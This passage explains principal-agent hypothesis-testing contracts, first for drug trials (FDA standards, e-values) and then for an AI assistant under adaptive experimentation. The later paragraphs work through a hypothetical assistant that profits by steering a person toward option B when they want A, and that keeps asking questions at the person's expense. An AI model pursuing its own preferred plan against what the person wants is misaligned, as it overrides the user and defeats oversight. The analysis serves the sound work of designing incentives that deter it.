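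Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company loses $5 million on average by testing a useless drug. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. If companies test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug has an 80 percent chance of passing, 56 percent of approved drugs would be useless. Reducing a useless drug's chance of passing to 0.5 percent would make testing it unprofitable again.

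Bates and colleagues prove that a contract prevents bluffing exactly when the company's reward, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value. They also compare simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming a total trial cost of $50 million. Requiring two successful trials makes a placebo unprofitable even if approval is worth $10 billion. If one success out of two trials were enough, the same placebo would earn $444 million on average.

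Their main contract covers a single set of data. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends it to agents that can stop whenever they like. If the overseer pays the agent only at the end, the contract prevents bluffing under every stopping rule exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. The overseer can also pay in stages, with a fixed sum each time the evidence first reaches a new level. If the hypothesis is true, a payment of r at evidence level a costs the overseer at most r/a on average, and these costs mustn't add up to more than the entry cost.

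Suppose an assistant gives up 1 unit of reward to start a session and earns 4 if the evidence for B ever reaches 4, which is a lead of one. If the person wants A, the assistant succeeds a quarter of the time and breaks even on average. If the person wants B, it eventually succeeds and gains 3. If the reward for success were 5 instead, the assistant would gain on average by pursuing B even when it knew that the person wanted A.

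This contract doesn't deter an assistant that is unsure. Starting from even odds, the assistant succeeds 62.5 percent of the time, so it makes an average profit of 1.5, and a quarter of the people who want A still get B. Chugg and colleagues also don't charge the agent for extra rounds, so an assistant could keep asking while the person spent time answering. Their contract also lets the overseer set a stopping time, which could limit the number of questions.

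The experiments are simulations, and a company's profit is easier to identify than an AI agent's interests. An overseer could make the entry cost and the payments part of the training reward, but that would control the agent's incentives only if the agent had no stronger reason to prefer the quick plan.
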